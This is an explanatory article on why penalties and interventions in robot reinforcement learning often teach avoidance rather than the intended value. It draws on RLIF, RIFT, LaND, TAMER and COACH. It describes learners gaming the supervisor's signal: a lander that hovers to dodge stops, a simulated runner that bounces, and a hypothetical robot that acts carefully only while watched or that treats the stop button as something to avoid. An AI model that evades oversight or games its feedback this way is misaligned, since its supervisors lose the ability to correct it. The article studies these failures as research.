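# When punishing a robot teaches avoidance instead of the intended value

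## How robots are trained with negative feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions, receives a number after each one, and comes to prefer the actions that lead to higher numbers. Roboticists use it for tasks that are hard to program by hand. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, describes robots that learned this way to push boxes, balance a pole, fit a peg into a hole and fly a helicopter. A negative number may stand for a collision, a person's "no" or a press of the stop button, and whoever sends it hopes the robot will give up the wrong behaviour. But the robot learns from the number rather than from the sender's intention, and there is usually more than one way to avoid a negative number.

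Suppose a kitchen robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the table passes close to a small child, and the child's parent says "no". The parent wants the pan to burn nobody, but the robot receives only the "no". What the designer or supervisor wants the robot to care about, in this case that nobody gets burned, is called the intended value.

### Rewards, returns and value estimates

At every moment the robot is in some situation, which the technical literature calls a state. The kitchen robot's state includes the position of its arm, the pan and the people nearby. The robot then takes an action, such as a command to its motors. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. After the action, the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. A penalty is a reward below zero. Kober and colleagues illustrate these terms with a robot that returns table tennis balls.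 Its state includes the position and speed of the ball and of the robot's joints, its actions are motor torques, and its reward could depend on the success of the hit and the energy used.

A real robot never observes the complete state of its environment. Its sensors are noisy, and very different situations can produce nearly the same readings. If the kitchen robot's cameras don't detect the child, the learning algorithm can only connect the "no" with things the cameras do detect, such as the pan or the parent.

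The best policy is the one with the highest return, on average, over all the ways things might turn out. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Suppose that lifting the pan costs the kitchen robot 1 point of effort, that passing the child brings a "no" worth −10, and that setting the pan on the table earns 20. With γ at 0.9, the return for the three steps is

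G = −1 + 0.9 × (−10) + 0.81 × 20 = −1 − 9 + 16.2 = 6.2

Leaving the pan on the stove earns 0, so the better of these two options for the robot is to walk past the child and take the scolding. If γ is lowered to 0.5, the same three rewards add up to −1 − 5 + 5 = −1, and the robot does better not to start. Neither total accounts for burns. The designer usually sets γ by hand, and Kober and colleagues warn that the choice often changes the character of the best policy. A low γ makes a robot short-sighted and can make its movements unstable. For this reason, Kober and colleagues find discounted sums a poor fit for much of robot control and often prefer to use a fixed number of steps or an average reward per step.

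The robot does not know the return in advance. Many learning methods therefore have it keep a value estimate, a learned prediction of the return from a situation or from an action in that situation, and correct the prediction after each step. A common correction rule, in its discounted form, is

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s′ is the next situation, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracketed term is the difference between the robot's original prediction and the sum of the feedback it received and the feedback it now predicts will follow.

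In this example, all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. When the robot passes the child and hears "no", its estimate for "pan in hand, child ahead" drops to 0.5 × (−10) = −5. On the next run, the robot lifts the pan at the stove and arrives in that same situation. If we ignore the small cost of lifting, the estimate for the stove falls to 0.5 × (0.9 × −5) = −2.25, although nobody has said "no" there. Penalties spread backwards to whatever tends to come before them. Over many runs, the 20 points for the delivery also spread back along the route, and the estimates settle near the robot's actual returns, provided it keeps making the trip.

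No one tells the robot the right action, so it has to explore by trying some actions whose results it cannot yet predict. It also has to use what it has already learned, and it can't use the same step for both. Trials on a physical robot are slow and expensive, and trials with a hot pan are also dangerous.

### Where the negative feedback comes from

The designer can write a penalty into the reward before training begins, such as −10 whenever the force sensor registers a collision. The program then applies the penalty in the same time step, every time, even when no one is in the room. But the penalty doesn't cover events that the designer failed to foresee or that the sensors cannot measure. No sensor can directly measure whether people stay unhurt, so the designer has to use something measurable that usually goes with it, such as contact or distance. Kober and colleagues say that good reward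 functions require a fair amount of knowledge of the task and are often hard to specify in practice.

A person watching a robot gives live disapproval after the robot has acted. In the encyclopedia entry *Robot Learning from Feedback*, Broekens gives the example of a cleaning robot that has just broken a vase in front of an angry user. Before the anger can change the robot's behaviour, software must recognise the user's face or words as feedback meant for the robot, then turn them into something the learning algorithm can use. The designer might add the person's signal to the coded reward, treat it as the target for the value estimate, or add it to the estimate directly. Broekens considers the best choice an open question. People also mix verdicts on what the robot has done with hints about what it should do next, so Broekens cautions against simply equating human feedback with reward.

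An intervention is a supervisor's act of stopping the robot or taking over its controls. Unlike a "no", it directly changes what the robot does next. The supervisor chooses when to intervene, often before any harm is done. In *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from takeovers, the operator may step in at any time step and does so when they predict that the robot is about to fail. *GAINS* (2026), a method tested on simulated and real robot arms, is based on the observation that human intervention signals arrive late and inconsistently when a robot issues commands at a high rate. If the robot takes ten actions a second and the supervisor needs half a second to react, the robot takes five more actions before the signal arrives.

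An intervention also has no inherent numerical value, so whoever designs the learning algorithm decides whether it counts as a penalty and which actions the penalty applies to. Designers have made different choices. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalises only the time step at which the human takes the wheel, because everything after it is the human's own driving. RLIF, as summarised in *UniIntervene++*'s (2026) survey of earlier work, also gives a negative reward at the start of an intervention, and it does not assume that the person's corrections are close to the best possible. *MILE* describes a scheme of this type in which every other step earns zero. Under such a scheme, any run without an intervention earns the highest possible return, regardless of what else happens in it.

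*Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robots in dexterous manipulation, spreads the penalty over several steps before a human takes over. The last step gets the largest penalty and earlier steps get progressively less, because it is less certain that they contributed to the takeover. The method also stops adding penalties after the first few interventions in a run, so that they do not outweigh the reward for finishing the task. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied real human corrections in robot manipulation and found that they were often suboptimal. Its algorithm instead treats an intervention as a bonus that encourages exploration, with an influence that fades as interventions become rarer. The same intervention can therefore lower value estimates in one robot and raise them in another.

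Pressing a stop button can act as a penalty even if it deducts no points. Suppose the parent presses it as the kitchen robot nears the child, and the learning algorithm records the stop as the end of the run. The robot has lost 1 point for lifting the pan and never earns the 20 points for delivering it, so it ends the run with −1, a worse score than if it had left the pan alone.

### Avoidance and the intended value

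For a robot, avoidance is behaviour that makes negative feedback rarer, whether or not it serves the intended value. The kitchen robot could wait until the child has moved or take the long way round the table. Either would stop the "no" and keep the child safe. But the robot could also refuse to carry pans, which is a form of freezing, or stay out of the kitchen altogether, which is excessive caution. It could keep away from the parent, who says "no", or take care around the child only while the parent is looking. In all these cases, the parent would say "no" less often.

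Some kinds of avoidance are worse than others. A robot that never touches a pan will not burn anyone, but the family loses a useful machine. A robot that has learned to stay out of the parent's sight may still pass just as close to the child, with no one there to step in. What a robot does to avoid punishment may match the intended value completely, partly or not at all, and the amount of negative feedback does not show which.

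"Avoid" describes the robot's behaviour and does not imply that it feels fear. A low value estimate is enough to make a policy choose something else. Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who study how consequences change what people and animals do, also define punishment of humans by its effect on behaviour. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a paper on therapies built on behaviour analysis, explains that punishment is any event after a response that makes similar responses less likely in similar situations, and that the definition leaves out pain and fear. A driver who parks across two spaces, hears a passer-by call it inconsiderate and does it less often afterwards has been punished in this sense.

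Psychologists have long known that punishment can suppress an act without teaching a replacement for it. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, compared two ways of training a rat in an alley. If the rat can escape a shock only by running to the far end, it learns that specific act. If it has learned to run there for food, and the experimenter then removes the food and electrifies the alley, it learns to stay in the start box, and any behaviour that keeps it there will do. Skinner (1953), in *Science and Human Behavior*, had already written that punishment strengthens any way of "doing something else", which is sometimes just holding still. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) likewise calls the behaviours that escape the punisher "unspecified and diffuse". The suppression may also be temporary. Estes (1967), in *Outline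 of a Theory of Punishment*, reviewed his 1944 experiments, in which rats that had learned to press a bar for food stopped getting the food and, for forty minutes, received a shock for every press. They pressed far less during that period, but their pressing partly recovered over the following days without shock, and in one group it rose above that of rats that had never been shocked. Psychologists still dispute what this means. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* recounts a 1966 proposal by Azrin and Holz that the rats may have learned to treat the shock as a sign that no food was coming, and so pressed again when the shocks stopped. Solomon rejected the general claim that punishment works only temporarily. He argued that severe shocks could suppress an act for good, and that most of the experiments with short-lived effects had given the animal no other rewarded way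 to reach its goal. When an animal did have another way, even very mild punishment could keep it off the old route for a long time.

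## What a penalty leaves open

A penalty rules out some of a robot's behaviours but does not determine which of the others it adopts. In a small enough world, we can count the behaviours that remain.

Suppose the kitchen robot meets only four situations: the pan is on the stove, the robot is holding the pan with the child ahead, it is holding the pan with the way clear, or it has reached the table. In each one it can carry on with the job, wait, or turn back. A fixed policy picks the same action each time a situation occurs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible policies. The parent says "no" whenever the robot carries on with the child ahead. Ruling out that action leaves 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 policies.

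The number of policies that never get a "no" is actually higher, because the parent can only object to things that happen. A robot that waits or turns back at the stove never meets the child with a pan in its hand, so the parent can't object to what its policy would have done there. This adds 18 policies, for a total of 72 out of 81. Three quarters of those 72 never lift the pan. Six get the pan as far as the table, but four of those then wait there or turn back with it. The other two finish the job by setting the pan down. When the child is ahead, one of these waits for the child to move, and the other turns back and tries again later.

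If, in each of the four situations, the parent instead objected to every action except the right one, only one policy would remain. A supervisor who catches every small mistake is close to this case, while a penalty for collisions is close to the first.

### Learning only from the moment of takeover

In *RLIF* (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots using a reward derived only from a supervisor's interventions. They reasoned that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has noticed a real problem, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment rather than stay out of that situation.

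The method works in rounds:

1. The robot starts with a small set of recorded runs, in which every step has a reward of 0.
2. The robot acts while the supervisor watches. The supervisor can take over at any time, steer for a few steps and hand back control, several times in one run if necessary.
3. The program gives −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to all other steps.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses all the data so far to look for the policy with the highest return, and the next round begins.

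The −1 lowers the estimated value of the situations that lead to it. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, a situation that always leads to a penalty ten steps later has a value of about −0.90, ignoring any later interventions. The robot therefore has a reason to change course well before the supervisor would step in.

Luo and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, on a two-legged walker, a hopper and a robot hand that turns a pen. They compared it with methods that imitate the supervisor. In DAgger, an expert gives the right action for situations the robot has reached, and the robot learns to copy those actions. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes over whenever they choose, and the robot copies what they do. The supervisors were trained policies of varying skill. In the table, pen scores are success rates in percent. On the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches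 a reference expert.

| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Walker | about 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Walker | about 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Hopper | about 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| Hopper | about 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

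RLIF's gains are largest with poor supervisors, because an imitator copies the supervisor's clumsy actions, while RLIF mainly needs the supervisor to recognise trouble. Luo and colleagues put the average improvement at two to three times the best DAgger variant. That is somewhat generous, because they also ran both imitation methods with random takeovers. With those variants included, RLIF's average score is 1.4 times the best competitor's on the pen, 1.5 times on the walker and 2.1 times on the hopper.

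This all depends on when the supervisor intervenes. Luo and colleagues assume that interventions become more likely as the robot's behaviour gets worse. Their simulated supervisor has a reference value function, a separate estimate of how good each action is. If its own action scores higher than the robot's by more than a tolerance δ (delta), it intervenes with a high probability, such as 0.95. Otherwise the probability is only 0.05. A supervisor can therefore judge actions well even if it controls the robot poorly.

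In the column for random timing, where the assumption fails, the walker's score with a weak supervisor drops from 102.9 to 19.1. In another test with that supervisor, Luo and colleagues replaced the reference value function with worse ones, and the score fell from 102.9 to 66.8 and then to 33.6.

They also prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best possible one:

V\* − V(learned) ≤ min(V\* − V(ref), V\* − V(sup)) + δε / (1 − γ)

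V\* is the return of the best policy under the true reward, V(ref) is the return of the reference policy the supervisor judges by, and V(sup) is the return of the supervisor's own driving. ε (epsilon) measures how often the learned policy's action differs from theirs. Suppose the reference policy is perfect, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.5. If the true reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. The loss is then guaranteed to be no more than 5 if the supervisor's tolerance is 0.1, but no more than 50 if it is 1. The proof also assumes that the supervisor's own policy would not draw interventions. An appendix explains that every policy that gets the top score from a strict supervisor also gets it from a more lenient one, so leniency can only add to the policies that get the top score.

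RLIF has worked on a physical robot. A seven-jointed arm, using camera images, learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance. A human operator took control by touching a 3D mouse whenever the arm seemed to be doing poorly. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a hook, and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds and the operator watched all of it, so the arm had little chance to do something useless without the operator intervening.

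Later results with people are less favourable. Participants in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when progress stalled rather than at the single worst action. In the same paper, four people supervised training on two simulated arm tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either task within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. The step limit may partly explain this, because HIL, which does not treat interventions as penalties, also failed.

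### The set of policies that avoid interventions

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) work out what a robot learns when its supervisor is less exacting. They study the emergency stop. The supervisor halts the run but, unlike someone who takes the controls, does not show the robot a better action.

They describe a policy by how the robot spends its time. The visitation distribution d(s, a) is the share of time that the robot spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps counted for less:

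d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

P₀(s, a) is the probability that the robot is in situation s and takes action a at the first step, P₁(s, a) is the probability of this at the second step, and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the kitchen robot has γ = 0.9, and the child is in its way but will move if the robot waits one step. A robot that doesn't wait lifts the pan, walks past the child, sets the pan down and then stands at the table for good. The shares for these four stages are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729, in that order.

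Next, let φ(s, a) (phi) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action a in situation s. The expected intervention rate is

I(d) = the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all situations and actions

If the parent always intervenes when the robot passes close to the child, and at no other time, three possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Time spent passing the child | Time spent setting down the pan | Expected intervention rate |
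|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| Wait one step, then deliver | 0 | 0.073 | 0 |
| Leave the pan on the stove | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention rate is a linear function of the visitation distribution. If the robot spends twice as much of its time passing the child, the rate doubles, and a distribution halfway between two others has a rate halfway between theirs. Each visitation distribution can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of situation and action. The points for all possible policies, including those that choose at random, fill a solid with flat sides, called a polytope. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side. Pronovost and colleagues call the set of points where the rate is lowest the minimal-intervention face. In the kitchen, the last two policies in the table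 both lie on this face, and so does every mixture of them. A neural network usually cannot represent every policy, so this description is an idealisation for a real learner.

If at least one policy draws no interventions, this face consists of exactly the policies that never take an action that might draw an intervention or lead to a situation where one can no longer be ruled out. For example, if the kitchen robot could carry the pan so fast that it could not stop before reaching the child, these policies would also avoid speeding up, even though nobody objects at that moment.

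In this reduced world, the −1 never occurs, so every step earns 0 whatever the robot does. RLIF's learning algorithm also gives a small entropy bonus for choosing actions more randomly, which helps the robot explore. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as the weight of this bonus shrinks towards zero, pure avoidance becomes equivalent to learning in the reduced world, where which policy is preferred depends only on the bonus and not on the pan or the table. If the bonus is too large, the intervention rate can get worse.

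How much this matters depends on how informative the interventions are. Pronovost and colleagues measure informativeness by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the minimal-intervention face. If the difference is small, the interventions are informative, because any policy that avoids them is nearly as good as the best one that does. Suppose setting down the pan earns 20 and everything else earns 0. The robot that waits and delivers averages 0.073 × 20, or about 1.5, per step, and the robot that leaves the pan on the stove gets 0. To close this gap, the parent would have to object to a robot that stands at the stove, to one that lifts the pan and then holds it, and to every other way of stalling.

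No rule for picking a policy from the face can solve the problem in general. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains at least two different visitation distributions, then for any rule that picks one of them, there is some reward under which another is better. The chosen distribution must differ from another in how much time it gives to some action in some situation, so a reward or penalty on that action in that situation alone can make the other one better. If parents in two families make the same objection to the robot walking past the child, but one family's sauce needs another hour on the stove, a rule that always picks the robot that delivers the pan would be wrong for that family.

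### A simulated lander that stays off the ground

Pronovost and colleagues tested the theory on a standard simulated lunar lander, which has to touch down safely on a landing area. They plotted the flights of an expert policy to find conditions it never got into, such as a fast descent close to the ground. They then set the simulator to trigger an emergency stop whenever the learner got into those conditions. They compared their method with a version of RLIF built on the same learning algorithm.

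The avoidance learner avoided the stops by keeping away from the ground, since a craft that never comes near the surface cannot descend too fast near it. Results also varied a lot between training runs, as one would expect if the objective does not distinguish between many different policies. The entropy bonus may help explain why the craft stayed up, because some actions near the ground lead to a stop, while high above it the craft can fire its engines in almost any way without causing one. Pronovost and colleagues do not make this argument, but it fits their result about zero reward.

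The stops in this test depended on where the craft was and how fast it was moving. In another series, a simulated supervisor judged every action in every situation and stopped the craft if the action's value was more than a threshold B below the best action's. Pronovost and colleagues set B at 1 for highly informative interventions, 3 for moderately informative ones and 5 for weakly informative ones. RLIF did well when B was small and got worse as B increased. A similar weakness appeared on a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah, where RLIF met the supervisor's standard by bouncing up and down while moving forward slowly, without learning to run well.

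The researchers also delayed the interventions by a fixed number of steps, so the −1 penalty fell on actions that might have been harmless. Without any delay, RLIF landed successfully in 62% of trials. With delays of 4 to 20 steps, the success rate ranged from 27% to 46%, with no clear trend and wide margins of error. At 32 steps it was 1%. Some delay is normal with human supervisors.

### Adding the prior policy as a guide

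If interventions do not determine the task, the robot needs another source of information about it. Pronovost and colleagues use the prior policy, which is the policy a robot has before it learns from interventions. A robot might get one by copying recorded demonstrations. The prior policy may be far from perfect, but it usually contains some information about what the robot is supposed to do.

Their method is called residual intervention fine-tuning, or RIFT. It gives −1 for an intervention, as before, and also charges the robot for moving away from the prior policy. At each step, the score is

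−φ(s, a) − ω × (difference between the new policy and the prior policy in s)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight ω (omega) is small, 0.001 in most of the lander tests, so avoiding interventions comes first. Among the policies that avoid them, each action in effect gets a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability under the prior policy. If the prior policy carried on with the job 70% of the time in some situation and turned back 5% of the time, the reward is about −0.36 for carrying on and about −3.0 for turning back. For the kitchen robot, delivering the pan and leaving it on the stove would no longer score the same.

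If training finds the best policy under this objective, the method guarantees that its intervention rate will be no higher than the prior policy's, and strictly lower unless the prior policy already had the lowest possible rate. The method does not guarantee that the robot will do the task better. For that, the prior policy must favor the better options among those the interventions leave open.

In the simulations it usually did. RIFT landed the craft under the rule that had kept RLIF in the air. In the delay tests, it succeeded in at least 99% of trials at every delay, even at 64 steps, where RLIF succeeded in 2%. Its advantage was greatest when the interventions were weak and the prior policy was good, so part of this resilience probably comes from the prior policy's existing landing skill.

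RIFT also usually worked well when supervision was unreliable. When the supervisor missed 99% of the moments when it should have stopped the craft, RIFT still succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 20% for RLIF. False alarms harmed RIFT more, because a stop also prevents the learner from seeing the rest of the run. When a typical successful flight had a 99% chance of a false alarm, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%.

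Pronovost and colleagues made the rule on descent speed so strict that it forbade some of the expert's own flying. RIFT still learned to land, but it came down more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and it sometimes circled back for a second attempt if the first one failed. Under another rule, based on horizontal motion, some RIFT craft crashed into the ground. That rule did nothing to prevent crashes, and the prior policy had ruled out only some of the bad options.

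How the program records a stop also matters. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for interventions to zero but let the learning algorithm treat each stop as the true end of the run. The lander still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. As with the kitchen robot's stop button, losing the reward that would have followed was enough to teach avoidance. RIFT therefore keeps a value estimate for what would have come next, as if the run had only been paused.

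Pronovost and colleagues also tested RIFT in a case where their theory predicted it would fail. They trained a prior policy from scratch on the intervention penalty alone, so it contained no information about the task beyond what the interventions supplied. This policy landed successfully nearly half the time, and applying RIFT to it hardly changed the success rate. A prior policy that chooses all actions with equal probability doesn't help either, because RIFT then reduces to RLIF.

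The supervisors in these experiments were fixed rules or policies trained on the true reward, and no humans took part. Pronovost and colleagues explain that they could not have controlled the strictness of real people precisely enough to test their theory. The finding that the lander stays in the air therefore comes from simulation, supported by a proof about idealised learners.

### A sidewalk robot trained on disengagements

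Avoidance alone worked well in an older case with a physical robot. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a small ground robot to drive along sidewalks. A person followed it with a remote control and switched off its autonomy if it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. Engineers call this a disengagement. The person then steered the robot back onto the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again. Kahn and colleagues reasoned that a robot that learns to avoid disengagements will thereby perform the task, so nobody needs to specify the task.

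Kahn and colleagues collected 17.4 km of driving over six hours, with 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres. They used the data to train a neural network to predict, from a camera image and a series of planned steering commands, how likely a disengagement was at each step. Because disengagements were rare in the data, they made sure that half of the examples in each training batch ended in one. While driving, the robot repeatedly compared thousands of possible series of commands, picked one with a low total predicted likelihood of disengagement, carried out its first command and planned again. The formula for choosing commands also had a term for heading towards a goal, but they set its weight to zero because the test routes had no junctions.

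On 2.3 km of sidewalk that was not in the training data, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a robot that imitated the recorded driving. Kahn and colleagues also tried a reinforcement learning method whose reward, much like RLIF's, was −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. It averaged 2.0 metres. They had to rebuild that method without its original code and train it on data that other policies had collected, so the low figure is weak evidence against such a reward. In a separate test on 1.3 km of new sidewalk, their own robot averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements at first and 218.3 metres after further training on its data from that stretch.

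The lander and the sidewalk robot had similar objectives, but only the sidewalk robot did its job, probably in large part because its actions were limited. The disengagements alone did not specify that it should follow the sidewalk. But its only action was to change its heading, and it could not choose to stop. With streets, driveways and obstacles around it, almost any way of driving on without a disengagement meant following the sidewalk.

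The test also measured success by the same signal that the robot had trained on. A robot that drove in circles on a wide piece of pavement would score just as well on distance between disengagements, provided the person with the remote control let it continue. If the robot had been able to control its speed, it could have avoided further disengagements by parking on the first safe stretch, because the person stepped in only for collisions, streets and driveways.

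## How people give negative feedback and how robots read it

When the parent says "no" to the kitchen robot, the parent may mean that nobody should carry a hot pan past a child, that the robot usually does better than this, or that it should not take the next step. A human helper would use the context to work out which. The robot's learning algorithm receives −1 and applies the rule its designer chose, and every such rule rests on an assumption about how people give feedback. If the assumption is false, the robot can learn the wrong lesson even if the parent never makes a mistake.

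### Three rules for the same "no"

Some early systems treated a person's feedback as an ordinary reward. In these systems, the robot adds up the future praise and scolding it predicts and looks for the policy with the highest total. It updates its value estimates using the usual update rule, with the person's feedback, h, in place of the reward, r.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) leaves the future out of this sum. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, explain why: a person who judges an action has already considered where it leads, so the robot does not have to look ahead as well. TAMER learns a prediction of the feedback itself, H(s, a), and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. Designers can fit the predictions with any standard method. A simple one is

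new H(s, a) = H(s, a) + α × [h − H(s, a)]

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) assumes that people grade an action against what the robot usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, model feedback as the advantage

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a now and following the current policy afterwards, and V(s) is the return from following the current policy throughout. The advantage is negative if the action is worse than the robot's average. Since the person has already made this comparison, COACH needs no value estimate and adjusts the policy directly:

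change in θ = α × h × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move those numbers to make the action more likely. A "no" makes h negative, so the numbers move the other way. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from receiving more adjustment just because the robot takes them more often.

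Suppose the kitchen robot is holding the pan and the child is ahead of it. It passes close to the child 60% of the time, waits 30% and turns back 10%. This time it passes, and the parent says "no", which counts as −1. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and the parent's "no" is the only feedback. For COACH, assume a common type of policy with one adjustable preference per action.

| Rule | What the "no" changes | Lesson for the robot |
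|---|---|---|
| Sum of feedback | The value of "pan in hand, child ahead" falls to −0.5. On the next run, the value of standing at the stove before lifting the pan falls to −0.225. | Lifting the pan leads to trouble. |
| TAMER | The predicted feedback for passing falls to −0.5. The predictions for waiting and turning back stay at 0, and nothing changes at the stove. | In this spot, do anything except pass. |
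| COACH | The probability of passing falls from 60% to 52%. Waiting rises to 37% and turning back to 11%. | Pass less often than before. |

The parent wanted the robot to wait, but the robot can't infer that from a single "no" under any rule. COACH raises the probability of waiting the most, but only because the robot already waited more often than it turned back. If it had mostly turned back, it would have learned to turn back more.

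### When praise and scolding add up

How well these rules work depends on how people give feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants used the mouse to send any value from −1 to 1, and Sophie's algorithm added up this feedback. All but one participant succeeded. On average, 69.8% of their feedback was positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie still got little right.

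Several participants said they believed the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have given up on scolding because the robot seemed to be ignoring it. A robot of this kind shows no immediate reaction to a "no", because the feedback affects its behaviour only when it is next in the same situation. The researchers proposed that a scolded robot should undo its last action where it can, for example by putting down what it has just picked up.

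Generous praise can ruin training for a robot that maximises its total feedback. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had people teach a simulated robot to reach a goal in a small maze, with one key for +1 and another for −1. The shortest route took 19 moves. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for steps away from it, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Walking straight to the goal earns about 17.4 before the run ends, while stepping forwards and backwards forever earns about 50. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit, and 86.6% of their trainers created one. The robots did the task best when γ was low, and their performance collapsed as γ approached 1.

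Feedback that is mostly negative has the opposite effect. If the robot loses 1 point per step, it loses 17.4 points on the direct route and 100 by wandering forever, so it hurries to the goal, as long as reaching the goal is the only way to end the run. Consistent with this, Knox and Stone also found that when γ was high, the robots that performed well had received the most negative feedback. This correlation alone does not show that the negative feedback caused the good performance.

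A trainer can also break a loop by scolding each backward step as strongly as they praise each forward step, which cuts the loop's return from about 50 to 0.5. The trainer then has to work out how strong each "no" must be to make the loop not worth repeating. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people choose punishments this way. Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. Each participant watched 24 different dogs make one move each and responded on a scale from a mild shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats.

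Of the 39 participants with usable data, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop, a route that returned the dog to its starting point with positive total feedback. One loop took the dog up the path and back down through the flowerbeds, and its feedback added up to +1.20 on average, slightly more than the maximum for a single step. Participants had marked moves correctly as right or wrong, although some had praised any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. As a check, the researchers asked participants what a dog would prefer, and 25 of the 39 thought, for example, that it would choose two scoldings and two praises over no feedback at all. A second group of 80 people produced loops just as often when the scale contained only physical feedback, such as taps and shocks, as when it contained only words.

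Since each dog moved only once, nobody in these tests saw a dog exploit a loop. Ho and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which people trained one dog over time, and in some of these the dog learned from the feedback. They report the same strong tendency to use reward and punishment as signals. People also seem to expect each other to use punishment this way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same message.

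The kitchen robot could fall into a loop of this kind near the child. When it steps towards the child with the pan, the parent says "no" (−1). When it steps back and then waits, the parent says "good" each time (+1 and +1). Each judgement is correct, but the round adds up to about 1 point, so a robot that sums its feedback has a reason to step towards the child again.

TAMER avoids such loops because it never adds one step's feedback to the next, but the trainer then has to teach the right action in every situation and cannot simply reward the outcome. Knox and Stone noticed that nearly all earlier researchers who trained machines with human feedback had chosen unusually low discount factors, often between 0.7 and 0.9, and these loops may be why. Knox and Stone also tried a different solution in the maze. When the robot reached the goal, they sent it back to the start and let its return continue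 to accumulate, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise. Robots then learned the task well even with a discount factor of 0.99. The problem partly returned when the learning algorithm mainly updated its estimates for places near the robot, as many practical algorithms do.

### Judging a robot by its usual behaviour

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step in the third round received an average of +9.8 if the dog had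 been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. So people praised the same step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and scolded it when the dog had already done as well or better.

Advantages follow this pattern. Suppose the parent would score rushing past the child 0, creeping past 5 and waiting 8. While the robot nearly always rushes, creeping has an advantage of +5 and the parent says "good", but once the robot nearly always waits, creeping has an advantage of −3 and the parent says "no". As waiting becomes routine, its advantage shrinks towards zero, so the parent can stop commenting on it.

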